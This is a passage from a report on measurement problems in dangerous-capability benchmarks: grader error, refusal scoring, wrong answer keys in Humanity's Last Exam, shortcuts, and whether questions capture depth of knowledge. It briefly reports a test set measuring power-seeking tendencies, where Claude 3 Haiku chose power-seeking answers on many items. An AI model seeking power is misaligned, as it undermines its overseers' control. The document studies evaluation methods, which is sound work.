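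The correction saves expert time mainly when one expert-marked sample is reused for many models, which requires the grader to have the same error rates on all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two AI graders put Qwen ahead by 12.7 and 11.5 points, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened Qwen's false lead to 33 and 22 points. The confidence intervals for all four estimates excluded zero, so each wrong result appeared statistically significant.

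This happened because both graders could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference $s - f$ was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval more than 100 points wide with one of the graders. PPI++, which combines the autograder's marks with expert marks on each model's own answers, identified the right leader but put its lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting $s - f$ for each model before relying on any corrected score. This was a deliberately difficult case, and results were better on mathematics questions, but a developer who applies last year's error rates to a new model is assuming that the grader's error rates are the same for both models, which was false here.

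*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed score by the share of accepted answers that humans confirm. On the petunia task, experts downgraded more than 70% of the plans they checked. If the checked plans were typical and all the downgraded ones fell below the pass mark, this correction would cut o1-preview's pass rate from 86% to less than 26%. The method needs expert marks only on accepted answers, but it can't account for good answers that the grader rejected.

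### Compliant answers and useful answers

All of these corrections assume that people have settled what a correct answer is. A model may comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. To take a harmless example, a model asked how to make yoghurt might reply, "Of course! Warm some milk, add the culture and wait." A beginner would still not know what to do. Another reply might say to add the culture at 85 °C, which is specific and sounds authoritative but would kill the bacteria.

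Two grading methods from 2024 treat such answers differently. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, gives a yes/no verdict on whether the model did what was asked. StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are, so the vague yoghurt reply would score low. The reply with the wrong temperature could still score high, since a grader can rate a false answer as convincing.

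*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that safety graders generally achieved very high agreement with human raters when their developers first validated them. It then compares four of them, including HarmBench's classifier, with a new collection of 6,642 human labels. On answers from newer models under adversarial prompting, the graders did on average "only slightly better than a random coin-flip". (GPT-4.1, a newer grader, came close to human marks on HarmBench answers in the comparison by Dev and colleagues.)

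The coin-flip result comes from a hard sample. Human labellers saw only answers that a StrongREJECT grader had already marked as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which any grader would get right, so accuracy over all answers would be higher. Still, StrongREJECT accepted many answers that people judged harmless, and false accepts inflate low scores most. The labels also measure only whether the model was trying to comply, so labellers could count an answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail.

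*SciHazard* tests usefulness more directly. Three doctoral candidates rated answers to 173 high-risk questions for how workable they were and how much danger they added beyond public knowledge, spending about an hour and a half on each. The paper measures how well automated graders agree with these ratings using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements most. StrongREJECT reached 0.28 with one grading model and 0.21 with another. When the researchers altered quantities such as temperatures so that a procedure would no longer work, the scores from graders that gave a single overall mark hardly changed.

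Li, Xiong and colleagues built a method that writes a ten-point checklist from retrieved sources and identifies the procedure's essential steps. It then marks the answer against the checklist and searches for each technical claim to see how easily people could find it elsewhere. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77 and 0.75. The comparison with StrongREJECT favours the new method, because the experts' ratings were combined using the new method's formula and StrongREJECT was designed to measure something else. The experts agreed with each other only moderately when they gave one overall mark for harm, and much better when they rated workability separately. Some of the disagreement between graders and people may therefore come from asking for a single mark.

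### Refusals as a scoring problem

A refusal contains no answer to mark, yet the benchmark still has to record something. Evaluators either count it as zero or remove the question from the calculation. Suppose that a model answers a share $a$ of the questions and gets a share $c$ of those right. The first convention gives a score of $ac$ and the second gives $c$. If the model would have got a share $u$ of the refused questions right, its actual capability is

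$$ac + (1 - a)\,u.$$

Counting refusals as zero assumes that $u$ is 0, meaning that the model could not have answered any question it declined. This can only underestimate capability. Removing refusals assumes that $u$ equals $c$, meaning that the refused questions were as hard for the model as the rest. This estimate is too high if the model refuses mostly hard questions and too low if it refuses mostly easy ones with alarming keywords.

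In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared their scores with those of earlier models, excluding refused questions. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, ahead of GPT-5.5's 53.2%. Counting its refusals as wrong answers would lower GPT-5.4's score to about 48% and put it behind. Had it answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from about 48%, if it got all the refused ones wrong, to 64%, if it got them all right.

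The range of possible scores becomes very wide when a model refuses most of a test. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. A hypothetical model that answers 9 questions out of 100 and gets 7 right scores 7% if refusals count as wrong and 78% if they are excluded. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 7% to 98%. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign in its charts.

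Models can rank differently depending on whether refusals are counted as zero or left out. *SciHazard* scores the harmfulness of answers on a scale that reaches 5. OpenAI's o3 refused 82% of the hazardous questions, and with refusals counted as zero, its average of 0.60 was the lowest of 19 standard models. On the questions it answered, its average was 3.37, the second highest. GPT-5.4 refused only 19% and had the lowest average on answered questions, at 1.78. Counting refusals as zero shows what a user would get from the model as tested, but the result can change with the setting. o3 Deep Research, a version of o3 that searches the web, refused only 45% of the questions, and its average with refusals counted as zero was 1.60.

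Both conventions also rely on refusals being easy to recognise. In SecureBio's ABC-Bench, a set of agentic biology tasks, GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at one task, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. In another set of tasks using AI tools for protein design, it sometimes declined, proposed a safer alternative and then did work that met many of the original criteria. Every run of one of these tasks contained a refusal, so removing runs with refusals left nothing to score, even though the model had earned marks.

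An evaluator who gives those attempts zero or removes them discards direct evidence of capability. Grading whatever the model submitted, and recording the refusal separately, keeps that evidence. It still can't show what the model would have done where it stopped completely. To measure that, developers can test a version of the model without refusal training. Switching off external filters is not enough, because the model itself can still refuse, as happened in SecureBio's tests even though OpenAI had disabled its biological content filters.

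## Question quality: wrong keys, unclear wording and shortcuts

Some answer keys and rubrics contain mistakes, and even a flawless grader that follows them will mark some answers wrongly. In a good question, the key is correct, the wording has only one reasonable reading, no shortcut leads to the answer, and a correct answer is evidence about the harm in question.

Each invented item in the table fails one of these tests. The "harm" here is that a beginner manages to make yoghurt.

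| Test | Item that fails it | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The key is right | "At what temperature should you add the culture: 5, 25, 45 or 85 °C?" Key: 85 °C | 85 °C kills the bacteria. The key should be 45 °C. |
| Only one reading | "How long does yoghurt take?" Key: 8 hours | The question could mean the time in a warm place, the time in the fridge or both. |
| No shortcut | "Why do you keep the mixture warm?" Options: to dry it; to clean it; so that the bacteria can multiply and turn the milk's sugar into acid; to colour it | The right option is by far the longest and most detailed. |
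| Relevance to the harm | "In which year did Stamen Grigorov first describe a yoghurt bacterium?" Key: 1905 | A beginner doesn't need to know this to make yoghurt. |

Wrong keys and unclear wording usually make a model look less capable than it is, while shortcuts make it look more capable.

### How wrong keys cap a score

If 10% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%, because it disagrees with the key on the other 10%. Weaker models lose less. Suppose that a share $w$ of the keys in a four-option test is wrong, and that a model's true accuracy is $t$. Suppose also that when the model gets a question wrong, it picks one of the three wrong options at random, so it matches a wrong key a third of the time. Its expected score is then

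$$s = (1-w)\,t + w\,\frac{1-t}{3}.$$

With 10% of the keys wrong, this gives:

| True accuracy | Expected score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10 |
| 80% | 72.7% | 7.3 |
| 50% | 46.7% | 3.3 |
| 25% (guessing) | 25% | 0 |

Wrong keys don't lower the average score of a model that guesses at random, because a random letter matches a wrong key as often as a right one. They do shrink the differences between good models, so the true gap of 20 points between the first two rows becomes about 17.

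In a test for dangerous capabilities, this error makes the most capable models look safer than they are. An evaluator who sees successive models level off near 90% might conclude that progress has stopped, when mistakes in the key are limiting the score. A score well above the ceiling is also suspicious, because a model is unlikely to get one without reproducing the key's mistakes. The most likely explanation is that the answers leaked.

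Wrong answer keys lower human experts' scores as well as the model's, so the errors partly cancel out when the two are compared on the same questions. They can still distort decisions based on an absolute score, such as a rule to "investigate further above 85%".

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a general benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Its organisers prohibited questions related to weapons of mass destruction. According to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. Software first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if they could answer it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the remaining questions,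 but they did not have to verify the full explanation behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. It used one of these agents, Crow, together with independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers*).

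One of the disputed questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that papers on the abundance of noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter. The question is a trick, and a chemist who gave the ordinary answer would be marked wrong.

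An official answer can contradict a published paper and still be right, because papers can be mistaken or disagree with each other. The exam's organisers ran their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset and reported in their paper that experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of the questions. They consider this normal for material this difficult. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the counting rule. The organisers' figure rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer disagreed with the official answer. Even at 18%, if all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 82% on that subset.

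### Why filtering for difficulty collects errors

Rejecting every question that models can answer makes a benchmark harder, but it also concentrates the wrong keys. A model that answers correctly will "fail" an item with a wrong key, so the item passes the filter. Let $e$ be the share of submitted questions with wrong keys and $p$ the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly. If the models never match a wrong key, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

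$$w = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-p)}.$$

Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of the 70,000 had wrong keys. All 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions. (This is a rough illustration, since some attempts may have been new versions of the same question.) Contributors who make few mistakes can therefore produce a benchmark with many wrong keys, unless reviewers check the answers thoroughly. The same applies to a biology benchmark whose authors keep only the questions that current models get wrong.

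### Repairing the keys

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to show where their answers consistently differed from the answer key. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs to faulty items, and a third group made the final decision.

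The team accepted 668 items as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score, so not all of the repaired items had wrong keys. But in biology and medicine, 38% of the items that did not pass the first check unchanged had an invalid answer.

After the repairs, the scores of the seven models in the main results rose by between 7.8 percentage points (Gemini 3 Pro, from 40.4% to 48.2%) and 11.5 points (DeepSeek-V3.2, from 24.9% to 36.4%). On the items whose question or answer the team had changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the changed items gives about 26% for most of the models, which implies that the team changed the question or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only items it used for scoring.

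Repairing the exam separated two models that had been tied but otherwise left the ranking unchanged, so a buyer comparing models would have learned much the same from the faulty version. However, the best model's score on the faulty version was about 8 points too low, and that error matters more for a safety decision.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as part of their evidence, so the new keys could favour the answers models tend to give, even though experts made the final decisions. The team also works for Alibaba, and some of the models tested were Alibaba's own Qwen models. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than most of its rivals. The 689 uncertain items may still contain wrong keys, which would make the measured gains too small.

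The repairs also changed how overconfident the models appeared. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Many of the answers that had looked confidently wrong had been marked wrong because the question or key was faulty. Evaluators could save expert time when looking for errors by sending an expert only the items where several strong models confidently give the same answer and the key has a different one.

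### Other benchmarks, including one for cyberattacks

Programming and mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. It had found faulty test cases in the related SWE-bench Verified earlier that year. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

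In an agentic task, the program that checks the result serves as the answer key, and it can pass a failed attempt or fail a successful one. Researchers who drew up a checklist for such benchmarks in 2025 found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted some empty responses as successes. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, changes to websites since the benchmark's release had broken some of the checks, so the Chrome browser tasks understated performance by 28%.

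The same researchers applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. This reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. The faulty checks had given agents credit for attacks that had not worked, so they overstated a harmful capability rather than understating it, as a wrong key in a quiz would.

The error rates in general benchmarks don't carry over directly to hazardous biology. WMDP had at least two experts check each question, which sounds more thorough than a five-minute review. But where evaluators keep hazardous questions private, outsiders like FutureHouse cannot check the answer keys. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission review about 110 studies of benchmark flaws from 2014 to 2024 and conclude that capability and safety benchmarks need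 as much scrutiny as the models they test. They also report that it is often hard to trace who made a benchmark's data, when and how.

### Matching the question to its marking criteria

A question can have a correct key and still be unfair if the marking criteria demand something the question doesn't ask for. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, two evaluators at the UK's AI Security Institute who have written hundreds of open-ended questions, address this in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. They say that if the marking guidance requires at least two of five listed points, the question has to ask for two. Otherwise a model that gives one good point will lose marks even though it answered the question as written.

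Extra detail in the guidance can also cause errors. For the question "What is the name of the current UK prime minister?", they advise against adding when the prime minister was elected. An autograder might treat the date as a requirement and mark down a correct answer that gives only the name.

The yoghurt rubric has this fault. The question asked only how to make yoghurt, but one of the five points was for chilling it afterwards. A model that reasonably stopped once the milk had set would score at most 4 out of 5. The author could fix this by asking for instructions "up to and including storage" or by dropping the criterion.

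Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's institute typically puts a draft question through two or three rounds of revision. In each round, people or AI systems answer the question, and the team reviews their answers and rewrites both the question and its grading guidance. If the markers struggle to grade the answers, the team takes that as a sign that the guidance needs work.

### How much unclear wording changes scores

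In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) measured how common such faults are in 12 general multiple-choice benchmarks. They used AI graders to check up to 1,000 questions from each against 19 rules that educators use for exam questions. For example, a question should be clear and have one right answer, the wrong options should be plausible, and every option should fit the question's grammar. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, the graders flagged over 90% of the questions for breaking two or more rules, enough for education researchers to consider a question unacceptable. Benchmarks drawn from real student exams had far fewer of these faults than those written by crowd workers or generated automatically.

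Ten models averaged 75% on the questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others. They did worse on the flawed questions in all 11 benchmarks that contained both kinds, so the wording probably accounts for part of the difference. The flawed questions might also cover harder subjects, which would explain some of it.

The writing flaws also affected which model ranked first. When Balepur and colleagues removed the questions with two or more writing flaws, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. No model moved more than two places. Random subsets of the same size changed the order less. Removing questions that had appeared online, or questions with shortcuts, left the order of all ten models unchanged. The top three models had started within about 1.5 points of each other, so small changes in score could reorder them.

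The AI graders that flagged these faults were only moderately reliable. The best single grader agreed with human judgements on the 19 rules with a kappa of 0.53. That is good enough to compare whole benchmarks, but not to delete a particular question without a person checking it.

### The choices-only test

Evaluators can look for shortcuts by hiding the question and showing a model only the answer options. If the model scores well above chance, the options contain clues to the answer. For example, the right option may be longer than the others or the only one with careful qualifications.

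The correction for guessing also gives a rough estimate of how many items have this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 40% on 100 questions when it sees only the options. The share of items with a usable shortcut is then about

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.20.$$

Now suppose the same model scores 60% when it can also read the questions. If it gets all 20 shortcut items right, it must have got 40 of the other 80 right, or 50%. Correcting that 50% for guessing suggests that the model knows about a third of those 80 answers. Applying the same correction to all 100 questions would have suggested 47%. The model may well know the answers to some of the shortcut items too, but its score on them can't show whether it does.

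One remedy is to remove every item that a model answers correctly from the options alone. With only one model, this would also remove about a quarter of the sound items, because the model would guess those right by luck. If evaluators removed an item only when three models all answered it correctly, and the models guessed independently, luck would remove only 1 sound item in 64. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so the actual loss would be larger.

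Shortcuts can seriously distort research on keeping hazardous knowledge out of models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on text with dangerous biology filtered out, and uses WMDP's biology questions to measure how much of that biology they know. With shortcuts in the answer options, a model that had learned none of it would still score above chance, so the filtering would look less effective than it was.

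*Deep Ignorance* therefore includes results on a "robust" multiple-choice version of the WMDP biology test, meant to be harder to pass through shortcuts, and on a cloze version. In a cloze test, the model sees the question without the options, and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation. The model can't compare the options, so it can't pick the odd one out. Cloze tests still have a weakness, because an answer's probability depends on its length and phrasing as well as on whether it is true.

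### When success without the question is legitimate

A high choices-only score doesn't always mean that the questions are bad. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might instead work out that the missing question was probably about recycling and choose the can for that reason, which would use the knowledge the question was meant to test.

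To separate these cases, they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. An AI grader compared each guess with the real question. An item counted as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right answer but failed to guess the question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this rule reduced the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

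That drop probably overstates how many of the successes were legitimate. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model could recover some of them from memory without reasoning. A model also may not have used its guess at the question to choose its answer. It might have picked the odd one out first and thought of a fitting question afterwards.

For hazardous biology, an evaluator who removes every item that models can answer from the answer choices alone may discard good questions that only a well-informed model could infer from the choices. The remaining set would understate what the model knows. Keeping all the items can overstate how much the model would help a person trying to do harm, because that person doesn't start with four answers, one of them correct. Reporting the ordinary score, the choices-only score and the score on a filtered set would let readers see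 how much the result depends on filtering.

### Relevance to the harm

A question can be correct, clear and free of shortcuts and still be uninformative about danger. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend asking what it would indicate about the risk if a model consistently got a given question right. To answer that, evaluators need a risk model of who might cause the harm and how. The UK institute developed its risk models and questions in parallel, using early test results to decide which scenarios to work out in more detail.

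The risk model also determines what kind of user the questions should represent. A specialist might combine ideas from two fields, while a beginner might have a common misunderstanding. For the yoghurt maker, "What temperature is suitable for adding the culture?" is worded like an exam question. A beginner is more likely to write, "I've just boiled the milk, so can I stir the culture in now?" Both questions depend on the same fact, but the second also tests whether the model detects a mistake that would ruin the batch.

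Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that question writers often drift towards exam-style questions. Ho and Berg complain that many questions in WMDP, one of the best-known hazardous-knowledge benchmarks, read like a science quiz, which suggests that it has the same problem. Quiz questions are still useful, since a model that gets the basic facts wrong is unlikely to give good advice. But a right answer to a quiz question is less closely connected to harm than a right answer to a question that a real user would need to ask.

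### Having models write the questions

WMDP cost at least $54 per question, which is a reason to have language models write the questions instead. Anthropic published an early example in 2022, a set of about 24,500 questions on traits such as the desire for power or wealth. People wrote roughly a third and language models wrote the rest, with crowd workers checking samples. The set tests a model's answers about what it would do rather than its capabilities, but the problems with the writing could also occur in a capability test.

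Researchers who re-examined the question set in 2024 found that human-written and model-written questions gave different results, even when they were meant to measure the same trait. The average difference was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. On questions about power, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

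Some of the model-written items had the word "CORRECT" or a hint in one of the options. Others had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. The answer keys for the categories on power and wealth were entirely inverted. If the researchers did not correct these keys before testing, the inversion alone could explain much of Haiku's result, because with two options an inverted key turns a true figure of 12% into 88%.

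The gap with the human-written set shrank to 2 or 3 points when a newer model wrote replacement questions, but only after the researchers had steered it towards the topics that people had chosen. The human-written questions were not a perfect standard either. An AI grader gave them an average of 7.2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.1 for the original model-written questions. Those model-written questions included the ones with hints and inverted keys, so a high mark from an AI grader is weak evidence that a question is sound.

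Models are also unreliable at improving existing questions. MMLU-Pro used language models to write extra wrong options for MMLU, an older general knowledge test, to make it harder. The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. The audit suggests that some of this drop came from new faults. The share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key says "zero", but a model had added "does not change", which means the same thing, as a wrong option.

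In another test, Balepur and colleagues gave three recent models TruthfulQA questions with a list of the faults in each one, and asked them to fix the questions. The share of questions with two or more faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%. At least a quarter of the rewritten questions had no faults left, but more than half had a new one.

SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test that experts wrote together with language models, had the fewest writing faults of the audited benchmarks that did not come from student exams. The audit did not check whether its answer keys were right. In hazardous biology, a specialist would still need to check the keys of a test made this way, because otherwise they can be no more accurate than the answers of the model that wrote them.

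## Why correct answers may not show depth of knowledge

A benchmark can reward shallow knowledge even if its questions are sound, its answer keys are correct and its grader is accurate. Making something in a laboratory or breaking into a network takes more than knowing the relevant facts. It takes at least four abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### Four levels of depth

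| Ability | Example with yoghurt | Automated format that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Knowing that the culture goes in at about 45 °C | Multiple choice |
| Applying knowledge to an unfamiliar case | Working out why a batch is still liquid after ten hours in a cold kitchen | A question that describes the case, preferably with a free-text answer |
| Joining many steps into a working whole | Planning 200 jars, from raw milk to delivery, with one small stove | A long written plan or an agentic task |
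| Physical skill | Feeling that the yoghurt has set, and filling jars without disturbing it | None, unless a machine does the work |

Multiple-choice questions can also test whether a model can work out why a batch failed, if the options are possible explanations. But the right explanation is then on the page, and the model only has to recognise it. Free-text questions remove that help, though a short answer still can't show whether many steps fit together.

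To show depth of knowledge, the model has to write a complete plan or make a finished product that software can test, such as a program. A written plan can contain a mistake that nobody notices until someone follows it. An agentic task exposes more of these mistakes because the model has to carry out its own plan, at least on a computer.

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to write down. Physical skill, which people learn by working with their hands, is only one part of it, which Ho and Berg call "somatic" tacit knowledge. People can put some of the rest into words when asked the right question, so a text-based test can cover it. For example, an experienced cook could explain that yoghurt needs another hour if it still runs when you tilt the jar, even if no recipe mentions this.

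### The argument that benchmarks miss depth

The argument is that short questions test facts one at a time, but causing serious harm requires someone to combine many facts in the right order, and to notice and fix errors along the way. A model that knows the separate facts could score highly without being able to do this.

A short question can test more than a single fact, depending on how it is written. Li, Xiong and colleagues complain that earlier science-safety benchmarks mostly test shallow retrieval, with questions such as what properties a compound has, and they count WMDP among the tests of factual recall. That description is fair for many WMDP questions but less so for those that describe a failed experiment in detail, because the model then needs several facts and has to judge which details matter.

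The claim about joining facts is stronger, because the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^n$.

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 19% |
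| 99% | 95% | 82% | 72% |

The models in the top and bottom rows would score only nine points apart on a quiz with one question per step. On the 20-step task, the weaker model would succeed about one time in eight and the stronger one about four times in five.

Repairing errors has a similarly large effect. If a model notices and fixes a share $r$ of its mistakes, its chance of getting a step right rises to

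$$p + (1-p)\,r.$$

A model that gets 95% of steps right the first time and repairs four out of five of its mistakes reaches 99% per step. Its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. A question that allows only one answer can't measure this ability. (Real steps are not independent, and some can go slightly wrong without ruining the result, so these figures only illustrate the effect.)

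*SciHazard* gives an answer a low provisional mark for workability if it lacks any essential step, however good the rest is. It also rates how hard the facts in an answer would be to combine, separately from how hard each one is to find. Li, Xiong and colleagues include this rating because public facts can become harmful once someone has assembled them.

Tests have also shown directly that models can handle the parts of a task but fail at the whole. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. Models could find and download the DNA sequences for a design even when the instructions did not name them, but they struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and newer ones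 may do better.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of about 1,900 biology research tasks, including questions about 101 scientific figures. In one version of these questions the model received the figure, in another it received the whole paper, and in a third it had to find the paper itself. Accuracy fell with each added step, although the model had to read the same figures every time.

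The same benchmark shows how an average can hide a weakness. Models' results varied widely across its 20 types of task on handling DNA and protein sequences. They did worst when they had to pick out or change a specific part of a longer sequence. A model with a good average could still fail a project because it lacks one of these skills.

This evidence suggests that a high score doesn't guarantee success at the task, but it doesn't show that high-scoring models usually fail. Training that improves a model's knowledge often improves its planning too, though success at whole tasks may come later.

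### Planted errors in LAB-Bench

Several question-based tests are designed to measure more than recall, which is mostly what WMDP measures. LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse released in 2024, covers everyday research work such as reading figures, searching databases and planning experiments. Its ProtocolQA section tests troubleshooting. The question writers introduced errors into published laboratory protocols, and the model has to work out what went wrong.

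A yoghurt version might change "cool the milk to 45 °C" to "cool the milk to 75 °C" and state that the mixture was still liquid the next morning. The model would then choose the change most likely to fix the problem. To do this, it has to connect a symptom with its cause as well as recall a temperature.

Ho and Berg object that it is unclear whether planted errors resemble the ones people really make, and that someone trying to cause harm could look up the correct protocol. The second objection is strong when the only fault is a changed number in a public document. It is weaker when a person has followed the protocol and the experiment has failed anyway, perhaps because an ingredient had spoiled, but a planted error in the text doesn't represent that kind of failure.

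If a test changes a number in a public protocol, a model that has seen the original may notice the change from memory, without understanding why it matters.

The 125 troubleshooting questions in LABBench2 (Laurent et al.), the successor to LAB-Bench, partly address this problem. Experts could submit their own protocols, some of them unpublished, and the model has to give its own answer instead of choosing one from a list. The protocols are also longer, and in some questions the model has to find the error in the full document.

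The new version still relies on planted errors. The writers had to choose errors that would cause a clear failure, and the prompt limits the model to naming one, because models tend to suggest several. These rules make answers easier to mark, but they exclude common laboratory situations in which an experiment partly works or has two things wrong with it.

Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that the original LAB-Bench made concessions, such as using multiple choice, to make grading easier. On the kinds of task that both it and its successor cover, models' accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on the successor. Part of the drop probably comes from models no longer being able to guess among options. On four-option questions, guessing adds an average of 12.5 points to the score of a model that knows half the answers. The questions are also new and often require the model to find its own sources,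 so the drop combines the effects of several changes and can't show how much the old scores overstated models' depth of knowledge.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to testing practical knowledge. Its 322 questions on working in a virology laboratory emphasize troubleshooting, and many include images. SecureBio chose methods with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. The question writers aimed for answers that people could not find online, and they designed many of the questions to require tacit knowledge.

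Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on VCT questions from their own specialities. They could score this low while judging most statements correctly, because VCT uses the strict multiple-response format, which gives credit only for getting every statement in a question right. For example, if every question had five statements and an expert judged each one independently with 74% accuracy, the expert would get all five right on only 22% of the questions.

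Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, mainly because it targets tacit knowledge relevant to making animal pathogens, while LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general and WMDP is closer to a quiz. They still doubt that multiple-choice results show a model would help someone in practice.

One reason for that scepticism is that an expert has already decided which observations to include in a VCT question. A beginner with a failed experiment has to notice what is unusual and describe it. If they leave out the important detail, a model that could have answered the VCT question may give them useless advice.

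AISI has tried to get closer to a real novice's situation by using image-based questions in its own tests. These show the model a photograph, such as one of a petri dish, and ask about it the way a novice might. The model has to find the important detail in the photograph. The novice still has to take a useful photograph, but doesn't have to know what to look for.

### Two troubleshooting tests with opposite results

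In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) introduced OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, another test of whether models can find out why laboratory work has failed. They used it alongside ProtocolQA and two other biology tests to assess gpt-oss before OpenAI released the model for anyone to download.

The models that Wallace and colleagues compared were very good at long written answers and at questions about tacit knowledge, but fell far short of experts at debugging protocols. The researchers gave gpt-oss extra practice on protocols in which another AI model had planted errors, but it still did not reach the experts' level. Ho and Berg's doubts about planted errors offer one possible explanation, though gpt-oss may have been too weak to learn the skill.

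AISI reports almost the opposite for models of roughly the same period, although both organisations call what they measure troubleshooting. On AISI's open-ended troubleshooting questions in biology and chemistry, a model first beat human experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model AISI tested did.

Differences in the questions, the marking or the choice of experts could each explain this. AISI's biology experts scored 44% on its troubleshooting questions, so those questions were hard for people too. Nobody can tell which result better reflects how much a model would help in a laboratory without testing the same models and experts on both sets of questions. A claim that a model "troubleshoots better than experts" should therefore include the name of the test.

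### Rare knowledge in World Class Biology

SecureBio's World Class Biology includes free-text questions that test knowledge only a handful of leading experts have, on subjects such as experimental design and specialised biological mechanisms. The rubric lists what an answer must and must not contain.

The second list matters because a model can mix the right answer with wrong ones. For a question on why a batch of yoghurt failed, a rubric might require the answer to say that the milk was too hot and forbid advice to boil the mixture after adding the culture. An answer that contained both would pass a checklist of required points, even though following its advice would ruin the next batch.

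A question that almost nobody can answer may still depend on one obscure fact, so answering it may not show the depth of knowledge that a long task requires. A beginner's project is more likely to fail because of an ordinary problem, such as contamination or a misread label, than for lack of knowledge that only a few specialists have. A high score on World Class Biology is therefore probably better evidence that a model could help an experienced scientist than that it could guide a beginner through the work.

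### Automated tests of whole biology tasks

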